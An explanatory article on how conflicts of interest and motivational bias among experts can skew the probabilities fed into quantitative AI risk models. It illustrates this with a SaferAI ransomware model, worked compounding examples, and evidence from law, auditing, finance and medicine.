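# Motivational bias and conflicts of interest among experts estimating AI risk

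## What are experts asked to estimate in an AI risk model?

Quantitative estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) depend largely on probabilities that experts supply. Some of those experts work for companies that build AI systems. Others campaign for tighter rules or have built their reputations on a view of how dangerous the technology is. Such interests can cause motivational bias, a conscious or unconscious distortion of judgment that comes from wanting a particular event, result or decision. How much harm this bias does depends on which numbers the experts provide and how modellers use them.

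Experts' estimates usually go into a risk model, which sets out the steps by which a harm could come about and attaches a number to each. The modeller computes an overall risk from those numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which broke reactor accidents down into smaller events, put a probability on each and combined the probabilities. In an AI risk model, the steps lead from a hazard, such as a system's ability to write malicious code, to a harm, such as money lost or people killed. Tests of a system's capabilities cover only the beginning of that chain.

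### A ransomware model, node by node

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds each model from four kinds of quantity: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

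One model concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms through a flaw in a public-facing web application. They copy the firm's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The modellers began with a baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers no real help:

10 groups × 200 attempts per group × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

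The 6.4% is itself the product of the success rates for nine uncertain steps in an attack. The modellers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attackers must get in (60%), run malicious code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%) and so on, until they encrypt the files (80%). Each quantity in the model is called a node. The success rates are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the chance of a step succeeding if the attack has survived so far. Because failure at any step ends the attack, the modellers multiply the rates.

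Some nodes can be estimated from existing data. The modellers based the cost of recovery on a survey by the security firm Sophos, in which companies of 100 to 250 employees reported spending about $638,000. Other nodes take more guesswork. The modellers found no usable count of how often a ransomware group tries and fails, so they estimated the number of attempts in three ways. They got 150 a year from a group's working hours, 350 from reported successes, and 400 from the steady run of ransoms that would keep a group motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the working hours. That choice is defensible, but using the plain average of 300 would have raised the estimated annual damage to about $154 million.

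### Why the records run out

Attackers publish very little, and what they reveal is mostly about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Few figures show how often a given type of attacker succeeds at a single step of an attack against a given type of defender.

To estimate how much AI adds to the baseline risk, Murray and colleagues needed to connect scores on benchmarks (standardised tests of what an AI system can do) with the success of real criminals. No objective data link the two, so they asked experts hypothetical questions. For example, if a given task is the hardest that an AI system can complete, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the system to succeed at a particular step? Experiments comparing people with and without AI help could answer part of this, but they are expensive and cover only existing systems, and nobody can run a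 realistic one on state spies attacking a defended target.

Cybercrime risk is easier to estimate than the risk from biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper from July 2026, notes that evaluators have no comparable database of biological attacks, and concludes that experts must reason about attacks that have not occurred. This lack of data also makes the finished model hard to check. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened.

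### Who supplies the missing numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts when data are scarce. In the best-known version, the Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds and receive anonymous feedback on the group's answers between rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) dates the method to work from 1963. However organisers run the elicitation, they aim for a single probability distribution that, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) puts it, represents the current state of expert opinion and can be used directly in a node of the risk model.

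SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware model, and nine accepted. Each had to make about 50 sets of estimates, then revise them after a discussion, a process that takes weeks or months. For its other eight models, SaferAI used a language model to simulate various experts. The choice of panel mattered a good deal on the ransomware model, where the two could be compared. The human panel expected AI to increase the damage by far more than the simulated panel did, in places by over ten times as much.

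Domain specialists, such as malware analysts or biologists, are the obvious people to ask. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts on risk modelling, rate specialists' estimates as the most valid, but few people know both the field and AI. Forecasters are a partial substitute. The best, called superforecasters, are generalists who have been highly accurate on questions that have resolved. Workshop participants doubted whether that skill would carry over to very technical nodes, and SaferAI had superforecasters lead the panel's discussion rather than provide estimates.

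AI safety researchers and the staff of developers (the companies that train the AI models under assessment) also take part in this kind of exercise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from June 2026, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Two years in a relevant role at an AI research lab or a governance or safety organisation was enough to qualify. Developer staff have an advantage because they can know things about an unreleased model and its safeguards that outsiders cannot. Some participants at the workshop wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models and outside evaluators to be free to challenge them.

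### How small shifts compound

A hypothetical chain of five nodes shows the effect a slight bias can have. Suppose a modeller wants to estimate the probability that, within a year, a criminal group uses a certain AI model to cause more than $1 billion of damage. The probability at each node assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Node | Starting estimate | 20% lower | 20% higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
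| A capable group tries to use the AI model | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The group gets past the safeguards | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| The AI model's help yields a working attack tool | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| The group gets the tool into its target | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| **Product** | **0.006** | **0.002** | **0.015** |

The starting estimates give a chance of 6 in 1,000. Lowering the estimate at each of the five nodes by 20% multiplies the result by 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance falls to about 2 in 1,000. Raising each estimate by 20% multiplies the result by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so the chance rises to 15 in 1,000. The low and high estimates never differ by more than 20 percentage points on any node, but the high total is more than seven times the low one. If the experts had given one overall probability instead, a 20% bias would have changed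 it by 20%.

Real chains can be longer. The SaferAI ransomware baseline multiplies twelve uncertain quantities, one for each of nine steps plus the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. Lowering each by 10% would cut the total from $102 million to about $29 million, and raising each by 10% would increase it to about $321 million. Murray and colleagues found the same effect with no motive involved. In their espionage model, the simulated experts' estimates had the AI of late 2025 slightly hindering elite attackers, and small reductions at several nodes produced a large drop in the total.

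A reviewer who looks at one node at a time would probably miss all this. In the ransomware model, the step of running malicious code has a best estimate of 50% and a plausible range of 20% to 90%, so 40% and 60% would both look reasonable. Reviewers do catch some errors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. But the test covered only one reviewer and three false numbers, and a biased estimate that stays inside the plausible range gives a reviewer much less to object to.

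### Independent errors and shared ones

Errors of 20% distort the product far less when they are independent. Suppose each of the five nodes is off by 20%, and a coin toss decides whether it is too high or too low. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, 20 leave the product between 0.74 and 1.11 times its starting value, and only one gives the full drop to a third.

Averaging over several experts helps in the same way. If the experts' errors on a node scatter with a standard deviation of σ around a shared lean of b, the expected squared error of the average of n experts is

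b² + σ²/n

Averaging more experts' estimates reduces the error from random scatter but not the error from a bias they share. With nine experts, no shared bias and a scatter of 20%, the average is typically off by about 7%. If all nine lean 20% in the same direction because they want the same outcome, their average is off by 20%, and averaging ninety experts with the same bias would not reduce that error.

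In the intermediate case, only one panel member has a motive to shade the estimates. SaferAI's simulation draws every node from one expert at a time, which keeps each person's linked judgments together, and then pools the results. If this method is applied to the five-node chain with a panel of nine experts who otherwise agree, one expert who shades every node down lowers the mean by about 7%, while one who shades every node up raises it by about 17%. The upward effect is larger because a product can rise a long way but cannot fall below zero.

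Experts' estimates can also share errors that don't come from motives. If testers fail to find everything an AI system can do, the estimate at every node that depends on their tests will be too low, and Murray and colleagues expect this to become a massive common cause of underestimated risk across models. They also accept that expert estimates can reflect personal biases, which they try to limit by using a structured protocol and combining several experts' estimates. Combining estimates can reduce biases that differ from person to person, but not a bias that the whole panel shares.

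### The decisions that hang on the result

Experts can have a reason to skew their estimates because modellers want people to act on the results. Murray and colleagues have in mind decisions about whether to develop or release an AI model and which safeguards to pay for. They also have in mind risk thresholds like those regulators already apply to aircraft, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

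AI regulation has also started to call for risk assessment. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating and modelling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, a phrase the Code does not define. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the assessments. Existing risk models are not ready to support such assessments, and SaferAI itself advises against basing decisions on its exact figures.

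When a threshold applies, a modest bias in the estimates can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any AI model with more than a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The starting estimates in the five-node example put the chance at 0.6%, so the developer must wait. If the experts shade every node down, the estimated chance falls to 0.2% and the release goes ahead. If the limit is 1%, the starting estimates permit the release, and shading them upwards would block it.

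The people who supply the estimates may have a stake in the result. A delay can reduce a developer's revenue and the value of its employees' shares. Jackson and colleagues expect AI companies to face strong commercial and geopolitical pressure to play down the risks of their systems. A researcher whose funding or influence grows with public concern about AI has a reason to welcome a higher estimate.

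## How does motivational bias differ from cognitive bias?

Risk analysts distinguish motivational bias, which comes from what an expert wants the answer to be, from cognitive bias, a systematic error that comes from how people process information, whatever answer they want. An expert may be right despite gaining from a low estimate, or badly wrong despite having nothing at stake. The difference matters in practice because modellers can remove some cognitive biases by asking better questions.

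In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, written for people who build risk models, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between an expert's answer and the correct answer under a formal rule, such as a law of probability. In a motivational bias, the judgment depends on how much the expert likes or dislikes an event, a consequence or a choice, though the expert may not be aware of this. For example, people who plan software projects often underestimate how long the work will take, even when nobody is pressing them and they gain nothing from a wrong figure.

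### Five motivational biases

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list five motivational biases. They did not have AI in mind, but each bias could affect a node in an AI risk model.

Affect is an emotional leaning for or against an outcome or an option. Suppose a modeller asks how likely a criminal group is to encrypt a hospital's files after breaking into the network. If the question describes patients dying while the computers are down, experts may give a higher probability than they would for an accounting firm with the same defences.

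On this account, confirmation bias is a desire to confirm one's own belief, which makes people unconsciously selective in finding and using evidence. When experts estimate the chance that a group gets past an AI model's safeguards, a researcher who has argued in print that safeguards are flimsy may recall the tricks that defeated them, while an engineer who designed some may recall the attacks that failed. Both could honestly report what they remember and still give very different estimates.

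Wishful thinking is the tendency to judge an event more likely because one wants it to happen. A security specialist who badly wants defenders to win may overestimate their chance of noticing an intruder in time. Evidence for this bias comes from games of chance, experts' long-range forecasts and large projects, whose costs planners tend to underestimate.

The undesirability of a negative event leads experts to be cautious. An expert whose best guess for the damage from an attack is $0.8 million might answer $1.2 million, because underestimating seems worse than overestimating. Some environmental risk assessments deliberately use cautious figures at every step, which can greatly inflate the total. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt are not quite consistent about the direction of this bias. In one passage they say experts give undesirable events lower probabilities, but their definition and their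 environmental example both concern estimates that overstate the risk.

The desirability of an option biases experts' estimates towards the decision they prefer. An employee who wants the company to release an AI model may underestimate the chance that criminals get past its safeguards, and a campaigner who wants a delay may overestimate it. This differs from wishful thinking because the expert may not want the event to happen. The campaigner presumably hopes that there will be no attack, which would lower the estimate, but also wants a finding that supports delay, which would raise it.

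This last bias is closest to what people usually mean when they worry about experts' interests, but it had the weakest support. In 2015, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence for it in decision and risk analysis. Their example was biased estimates of probability and impact in risk assessments by Defra, the British environment ministry. Experimenters in other fields have measured the effect of stakes more directly.

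### Why logic corrects some biases and not others

Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that a group gets past the safeguards, and a 45% chance that it gets past them and builds a working attack tool. The second figure cannot be higher than the first. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and few people defend it once someone shows them the logic. The analyst can then ask separately for the chance that the group gets past the safeguards (40%) and the chance that it builds the tool once it has done so (say 30%), and multiply them to get 12%.

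The same approach works for base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how common something is and attend only to the details of the case. The analyst asks for the base rate separately. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt attribute such errors to a poor strategy, which experts will usually replace with a better one. Some other cognitive biases are much harder to correct. Anchoring, in which people start from an initial number and adjust too little, tends to persist despite logic and training, as does overconfidence, which makes experts' ranges too narrow.

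They consider all motivational biases hard to correct, though they assert this more than they argue for it. One possible reason is that biased estimates can still obey every law of probability, which leaves the analyst no contradiction to point out. For example, a motivated expert can lower the 40% to 32% and the 30% to 24%, which reduces the product from 12% to 7.7%. Splitting the question into more nodes may only give the expert more estimates to bias.

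Although motivational biases are hard to correct, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list decomposition, hypothetical bets and scoring rules among the remedies for wishful thinking. They also warn that a panel trying to reach consensus can magnify its members' wishful thinking. *Individual and group biases in value and uncertainty judgments* (2018) keeps the distinction between cognitive and motivational biases and adds a separate category for group biases.

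### From shaded answers to shaded beliefs

The distinction goes back at least to the 1970s, when the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute interviewed experts and turned their judgments into probability distributions. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes this practice. The group's later handbook, *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), divides the sources of bias into motivational and cognitive.

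Stael von Holstein and Matheson define motivational bias as a conscious or unconscious adjustment of a person's answers, driven by the rewards they expect for different answers. A project manager may overstate how well a new project will perform to protect its funding. A sales manager may forecast low sales so that the forecast is easier to beat. An expert may also hide some uncertainty because others expect someone in that position to know. A personal stake can therefore make an expert's range too narrow without changing their best estimate.

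One definition of bias is a gap between what people know and what they report. The psychologist Ziva Kunda focused instead on how motives change what people believe. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), she distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Accuracy goals make people think harder. In one set of experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments anchored less when estimating probabilities. But accuracy goals do not remove every bias, because people also need to know a better way of reasoning.

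Directional goals lead people to search their memories for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. In one study, researchers led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group came up with more memories of their own introverted behaviour, and in a follow-up study, people led to favour introversion also recalled such memories faster. Because people don't notice that their search is selective, they keep what Kunda, following earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity". But they reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Extraverts who had been led to favour introversion, for example, still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did.

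Thin evidence makes it easier for experts to build a case for the answer they prefer. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) cites jury research in which outside influences swayed verdicts more when the evidence was ambiguous. The evidence for many nodes in an AI risk model is similarly ambiguous, so an expert can defend a wide range of answers without saying anything false.

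### Conflicts of interest, lies, slants and safety margins

Arguments about biased experts often treat four different things as one, including conflict of interest. An expert has a conflict of interest when their stake could distort a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does. An employee who owns shares in an AI company has one before giving any estimate, and still has one if the estimate proves accurate. MacCoun was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists with tobacco-industry funding acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. He added that this did not clear them of responsibility for their professional conduct.

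An expert who deliberately misstates a risk reports a number they don't believe, such as writing 1% when they believe 10%. MacCoun distinguishes fraud, in which people fabricate, conceal or distort evidence, from advocacy, in which they emphasise the evidence that suits them. He considers advocacy defensible when everyone knows it is happening, as in a courtroom. That condition is not met in an elicitation panel, because the modeller takes each number as the expert's real belief.

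If the bias is unconscious, the expert sincerely believes the risk is 1%, but would believe it was higher if they didn't want a low answer, so appeals to honesty are unlikely to help. In an experiment that Kunda describes, people judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views, and telling them to be objective made no difference. The bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

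An expert who gives a conservative estimate and says so misleads nobody. For example, the expert might say, "My best guess is 6%, but use 12% to be safe," and the modeller can keep both numbers. The estimate becomes misleading if the explanation gets lost and the 12% goes into the model as a best guess.

It is cleaner to put the caution into the decision. MacCoun gives a formula for the probability at which someone should accept a claim, here the claim that an AI model is dangerous:

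p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a missed danger + cost of a false alarm)

If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. A company using this rule would hold back the AI model once the chance of danger passed 10%. An expert who believes 6% but reports 12% out of caution would trigger the delay, and the company would count the same caution twice, because the threshold already includes it. Two people who agree on the probability can still disagree about a release if they weigh the two errors differently.

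### One expert says 1%, the others say 10%

Suppose a modeller asks nine experts for the probability that a criminal group with full access to a certain AI model will write working ransomware. Eight answer about 10%. The ninth works for the company that trained the model and answers 1%. The employer is the most noticeable difference, but other factors could explain the lower estimate.

The ninth expert may have anchored on a low figure, such as an old estimate for a weaker model. The outsiders may have seen recent attacks that the employee missed, or the employee may have seen internal tests. The nine may also have understood the question differently. If the employee estimated a 10% chance that a group would get full access and a 10% chance that it would succeed with that access, multiplying the two would give 1% without any real disagreement. Murray and colleagues note that experts who estimate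 narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism.

Each explanation predicts a different response when the modeller changes the conditions.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Give comparable experts different starting figures, or none | Estimates follow the starting figure, whoever the employer is |
| Missing information | Share all the evidence in writing, then ask again | The gap narrows, from either side |
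| Different reading of the question | Restate the condition and ask for the reasoning | The 1% becomes about 10% |
| Career interest | Keep the evidence the same but say that a rival company trained the AI model | Estimates from the company's staff rise |

None of these tests is conclusive when applied to one person. If the ninth expert raises their estimate from 1% to 7% after a discussion like the one SaferAI held, the cause could be new information or discomfort at being the odd one out.

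Tests for career interest need even more care. Promising experts that their employer will never see their answers could expose a deliberate misstatement, because someone who says 1% but privately believes 10% could then say 10%. It would probably not expose an unconscious slant, because an expert with that slant really believes 1%. To detect a slant, the modeller could show many of the company's staff the same test results, attribute them at random to their own company or to a rival, and compare the answers. If the answers did not differ, the staff might have thought the risk was low before they joined. That would be a selection effect, a difference that exists because people with certain views joined the group.

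Psychologists have used similar methods in the laboratory to separate the effects of motive and anchoring. In experiments on cognitive dissonance, researchers induced people to give a speech for a position they opposed, and the speakers' attitudes then moved towards it. Attitudes did not move when people had little choice about giving the same speech. The speech could have acted as an anchor in both cases, so Kunda thinks anchoring alone is unlikely to explain the change.

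The eight experts who agree should get the same checks. MacCoun points out that a disagreement between two judges does not show which of them is wrong, and both may be. If all eight depend on grants for studying AI-enabled crime, their agreement could partly reflect that shared interest.

### How well the distinction holds up

Confirmation bias is hard to classify. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call it motivational, but psychologists often treat it as cognitive because it also appears when nobody cares about the answer. People commonly test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. In one experiment that Kunda cites, people read about a stranger and judged some days later whether the stranger suited a certain job. Those asked about a job for an extravert recalled more facts that fitted an extravert, and those asked about a job for an introvert recalled more that fitted an introvert. Neither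 group had an obvious reason to prefer one answer. An expert could make the same error after an innocent question such as "How might an attacker defeat these safeguards?"

Kunda suggested that a motive might only make people ask themselves a slanted question, such as whether their own product is safe, and that ordinary thinking would then find the supporting evidence. She conceded that if this is all a motive does, many of the distinctions between motivated and cognitive processes would no longer hold.

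The experiment on judging unwelcome research has led to a similar dispute. Charles Lord, one of the experimenters, argued that the bias must be cognitive, because instructing people to think differently removed it, while asking them to be fair did not. MacCoun finds this questionable, since such an instruction might also counteract a motive. He expects few clear winners in such debates.

The distinction is therefore more useful for asking what causes a bias than for sorting biases into two categories. If changing only an expert's stake in the answer would change the estimate, a motive is influencing it, even if it does so through selective memory. Experiments can test this, at least for groups of experts.

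### A biased source can still be right

Proof that an expert had a motive for bias would not show that the expert's estimate is wrong. For example, how easily criminals can get past a safeguard does not depend on who employs the person estimating it. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. MacCoun observes that it is easier to accuse someone of bias than to establish it, and that the accuser may be the one who is biased. Partisans on both sides of a dispute tend to see the same news coverage as favouring their opponents. In a study of experts on extrasensory perception, sceptics showed a stronger preference than parapsychologists for research that agreed with their own views.

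A motive can also help people find real mistakes. In a 1977 experiment by Michael Mahoney, reviewers read versions of a manuscript with the same methods but different results. When the results went against their own views, reviewers judged the methods more harshly and were more likely to spot an error that Mahoney had left in by accident.

The source of a claim matters when people have only the expert's word to go on. Suppose a disinterested expert would call a risk low in 90% of cases where it is low and in 10% of cases where it is high. A listener who started at even odds should be 90% confident that the risk is low after hearing the expert say so. If a company's employee would call the risk low in 90% of cases where it is low and in 60% where it is high, the same statement justifies only 60% confidence. An employee who would call the risk low regardless gives the listener no information,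 so confidence stays at 50%. That is a reason to ignore the reassurance, but not to conclude that the risk is high. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who would call the risk high whatever the evidence. The listener can learn more from either person by asking for the evidence behind the claim and checking it.

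## How far do stakes move expert judgment where the effect has been measured?

Most measurements of how stakes affect judgment come from law, auditing, finance and medicine. The best experiments give everyone the same evidence, randomly assign people to one of two sides, and compare their answers. Random assignment rules out a selection effect because people can't choose the side they already agree with. It also reveals bias when nobody knows the right answer because, as Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, if two sides make systematically different predictions about the same event, at least one side must be wrong.

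### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

Courts often ask psychologists how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) lists three reasons why, in real cases, experts for the prosecution may give higher estimates than experts for the defence: the expert may be a "hired gun", may lean unconsciously towards the side that hired them, or may hold unusual views that led the lawyers to pick them. Because lawyers look for sympathetic experts, researchers cannot use court records to separate the third explanation from the other two.

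In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived them into believing they were consulting for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts would.

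This study is probably the closest existing parallel to an AI risk elicitation, since practising professionals used structured methods to assess a future harm. Selection cannot explain the gap, but the experts' loyalty to the side that hired them, or their hope of more work from it, could. The scores don't show whether anyone skewed them deliberately. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could see how they compared. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not recognise the bias in themselves.

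### Bias that starts with the reading

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, reports an experiment on when the bias begins. Pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both negotiators read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for getting within $5,000. If they could not settle, the judge's figure applied and both paid legal costs.

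Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their prediction. Both groups had the same reasons to want a good deal once bargaining started, yet 28% of the pairs who had known their side from the start failed to settle, against 6% of the others. In his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the economist David Autor gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once it exists.

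A replication weakens this result somewhat. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, also found fewer settlements among people who knew their side before reading, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis compared the original finding with no effect and mostly favored no effect. They still called the replication a success, partly because the mechanism held up, with participants' self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounting for the whole effect of knowing their side early.

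The evidence that taking a side skews predictions is stronger than the evidence about timing. In earlier experiments with the motorcycle case, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as high, on average, as defendants did. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the case again with 98 business students and found a gap of $21,783 between the two sides' predictions. The judge had awarded $30,560. In a second group, they asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting, and the gap fell to $4,676. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

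The bias also appears quickly. Spamann randomly assigned roles to 391 law students in mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. In most of the classes, students learned their role and argued the case within about 40 minutes. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Students who had played the judge fell in between. Reminding some students to give their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

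Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this, because the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a reason to want a particular answer. One alternative is that people adjust their reading of the evidence until it forms a coherent story. In experiments described in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), assigned roles biased people's verdicts and also shifted their view of the evidence to fit. For someone building a risk model, the timing of the bias matters more than its name, because if an expert has spent years reading about AI from one side, removing the stake on the day of the elicitation may be too late.

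### Paying people to be accurate

If people knowingly slant their answers, a reward for accuracy should make them stop. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and one adviser for each side. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers gave their clients a valuation, then gave the experimenters a private one. They would earn an extra $3 if the private valuation came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

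The professors valued the company at $14 million. In private, the sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated the effect. On average, the sellers' advisers thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups.

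Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some whatever future business the client chose to give them. The pay scheme had no detectable effect on the private valuations, and advisers on a flat fee favoured their client too. In a follow-up experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and there was still a gap in valuations, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their client seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

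Money may still matter. Each pay scheme had only about nineteen advisers, split between the two sides, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The sums were also tiny compared with a salary or a block of shares. The experiment does show that people can become biased without any financial interest in the answer, simply by working for someone who has one. A disclosure form that covers only financial interests would miss this source of bias.

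The same researchers gave professional auditors a weaker version of the test. They asked 139 auditors at a large accounting firm to judge five ambiguous cases, telling half that the company had hired them and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The eight-point difference is modest, but it came from a line or two of text about an imaginary client. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

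### Analysts and drug trials

Outside the laboratory, the stakes are larger and last longer, but nobody assigns them at random. Stock analysts are a well-studied case. A bank that helps a company first sell shares to the public, called the underwriter, often employs analysts who then advise investors on whether to buy those shares. An analyst who helps win such business may earn a bonus two to four times as large as other analysts'.

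*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after analysts were first allowed to comment, those at the lead underwriter issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Over two years from the share sale, companies recommended by their own underwriter returned over 50 percentage points less than those recommended by other brokers. If the underwriters had simply known more about these companies, their picks should have done better.

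Michaely and Womack compared each brokerage's recommendations of its clients with its recommendations of other companies. The non-clients performed better at 12 of 14 brokerages, so differences in skill don't explain the result either. But a company may choose a brokerage because the analysts there already like the company, and the most enthusiastic brokerage is the one most likely to be too optimistic. That would produce the same pattern even if every analyst sincerely reported an opinion formed before the brokerage had any stake. We also can't tell from the figures whether the analysts believed what they published.

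In medicine, the best summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated that evidence low quality. The reviewers had only four papers on side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

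Poor methods, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of the checks and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several other ways the reviewers say a sponsor can affect the outcome, including how a study frames its question, how the researchers analyse the data and which results they report. Companies may also choose to fund trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

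So the figure of 1.27 combines biased judgment with selection and with choices about what to study and publish. Another of the review's findings is closer to a measure of judgment alone. In sponsored studies, the written conclusions agreed with the study's own results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. The data are already fixed when the conclusions are written, so only people's descriptions of them can vary. That comparison is based on six papers.

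### When wanting an outcome makes no difference

Other researchers have had trouble finding any effect of desire on probability estimates. In the classic experiment, people learn what share of a pack of cards is marked, then draw a card. Drawing a marked card sometimes wins them something and sometimes loses them something. When psychologists asked students in 1953 whether they expected to draw a marked card, 61% of the answers were yes when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

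*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) combined the experiments of this kind. Across 12 samples and 841 people making yes-or-no predictions, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If half of the participants predicted a card they didn't want, about 69% would predict one they did. But when experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the effect averaged only 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples and 286 people, and half of the individual effects were towards pessimism. One explanation is that people who must guess between two equally likely cards choose the one they want without believing it is more likely.

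Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, tested in seven experiments whether people judge an outcome more likely because they want it, and mostly failed to find the effect. Elicitation panels usually provide probabilities, so this is a serious challenge to the simple view that experts' wishes bias their estimates. In some experiments, people estimated the chance of drawing a certain colour from a grid or a jar of beads. In others, they read stories about two firms competing for a contract, and details that made one firm more likeable did not make people think it more likely to win. The experiments found slight evidence of bias when participants would win money if a particular contestant won. In the last experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would win a prize if it did gave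 no higher estimates than those who would win if it didn't.

Krizan and Windschitl also warn that a link between what people want and what they expect does not by itself show that their wishes shaped their expectations. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Both groups may have been wishful, but they may also have had different information that shaped both their preferences and their forecasts. A survey in which AI campaigners and AI company staff gave different probabilities of disaster would have the same problem.

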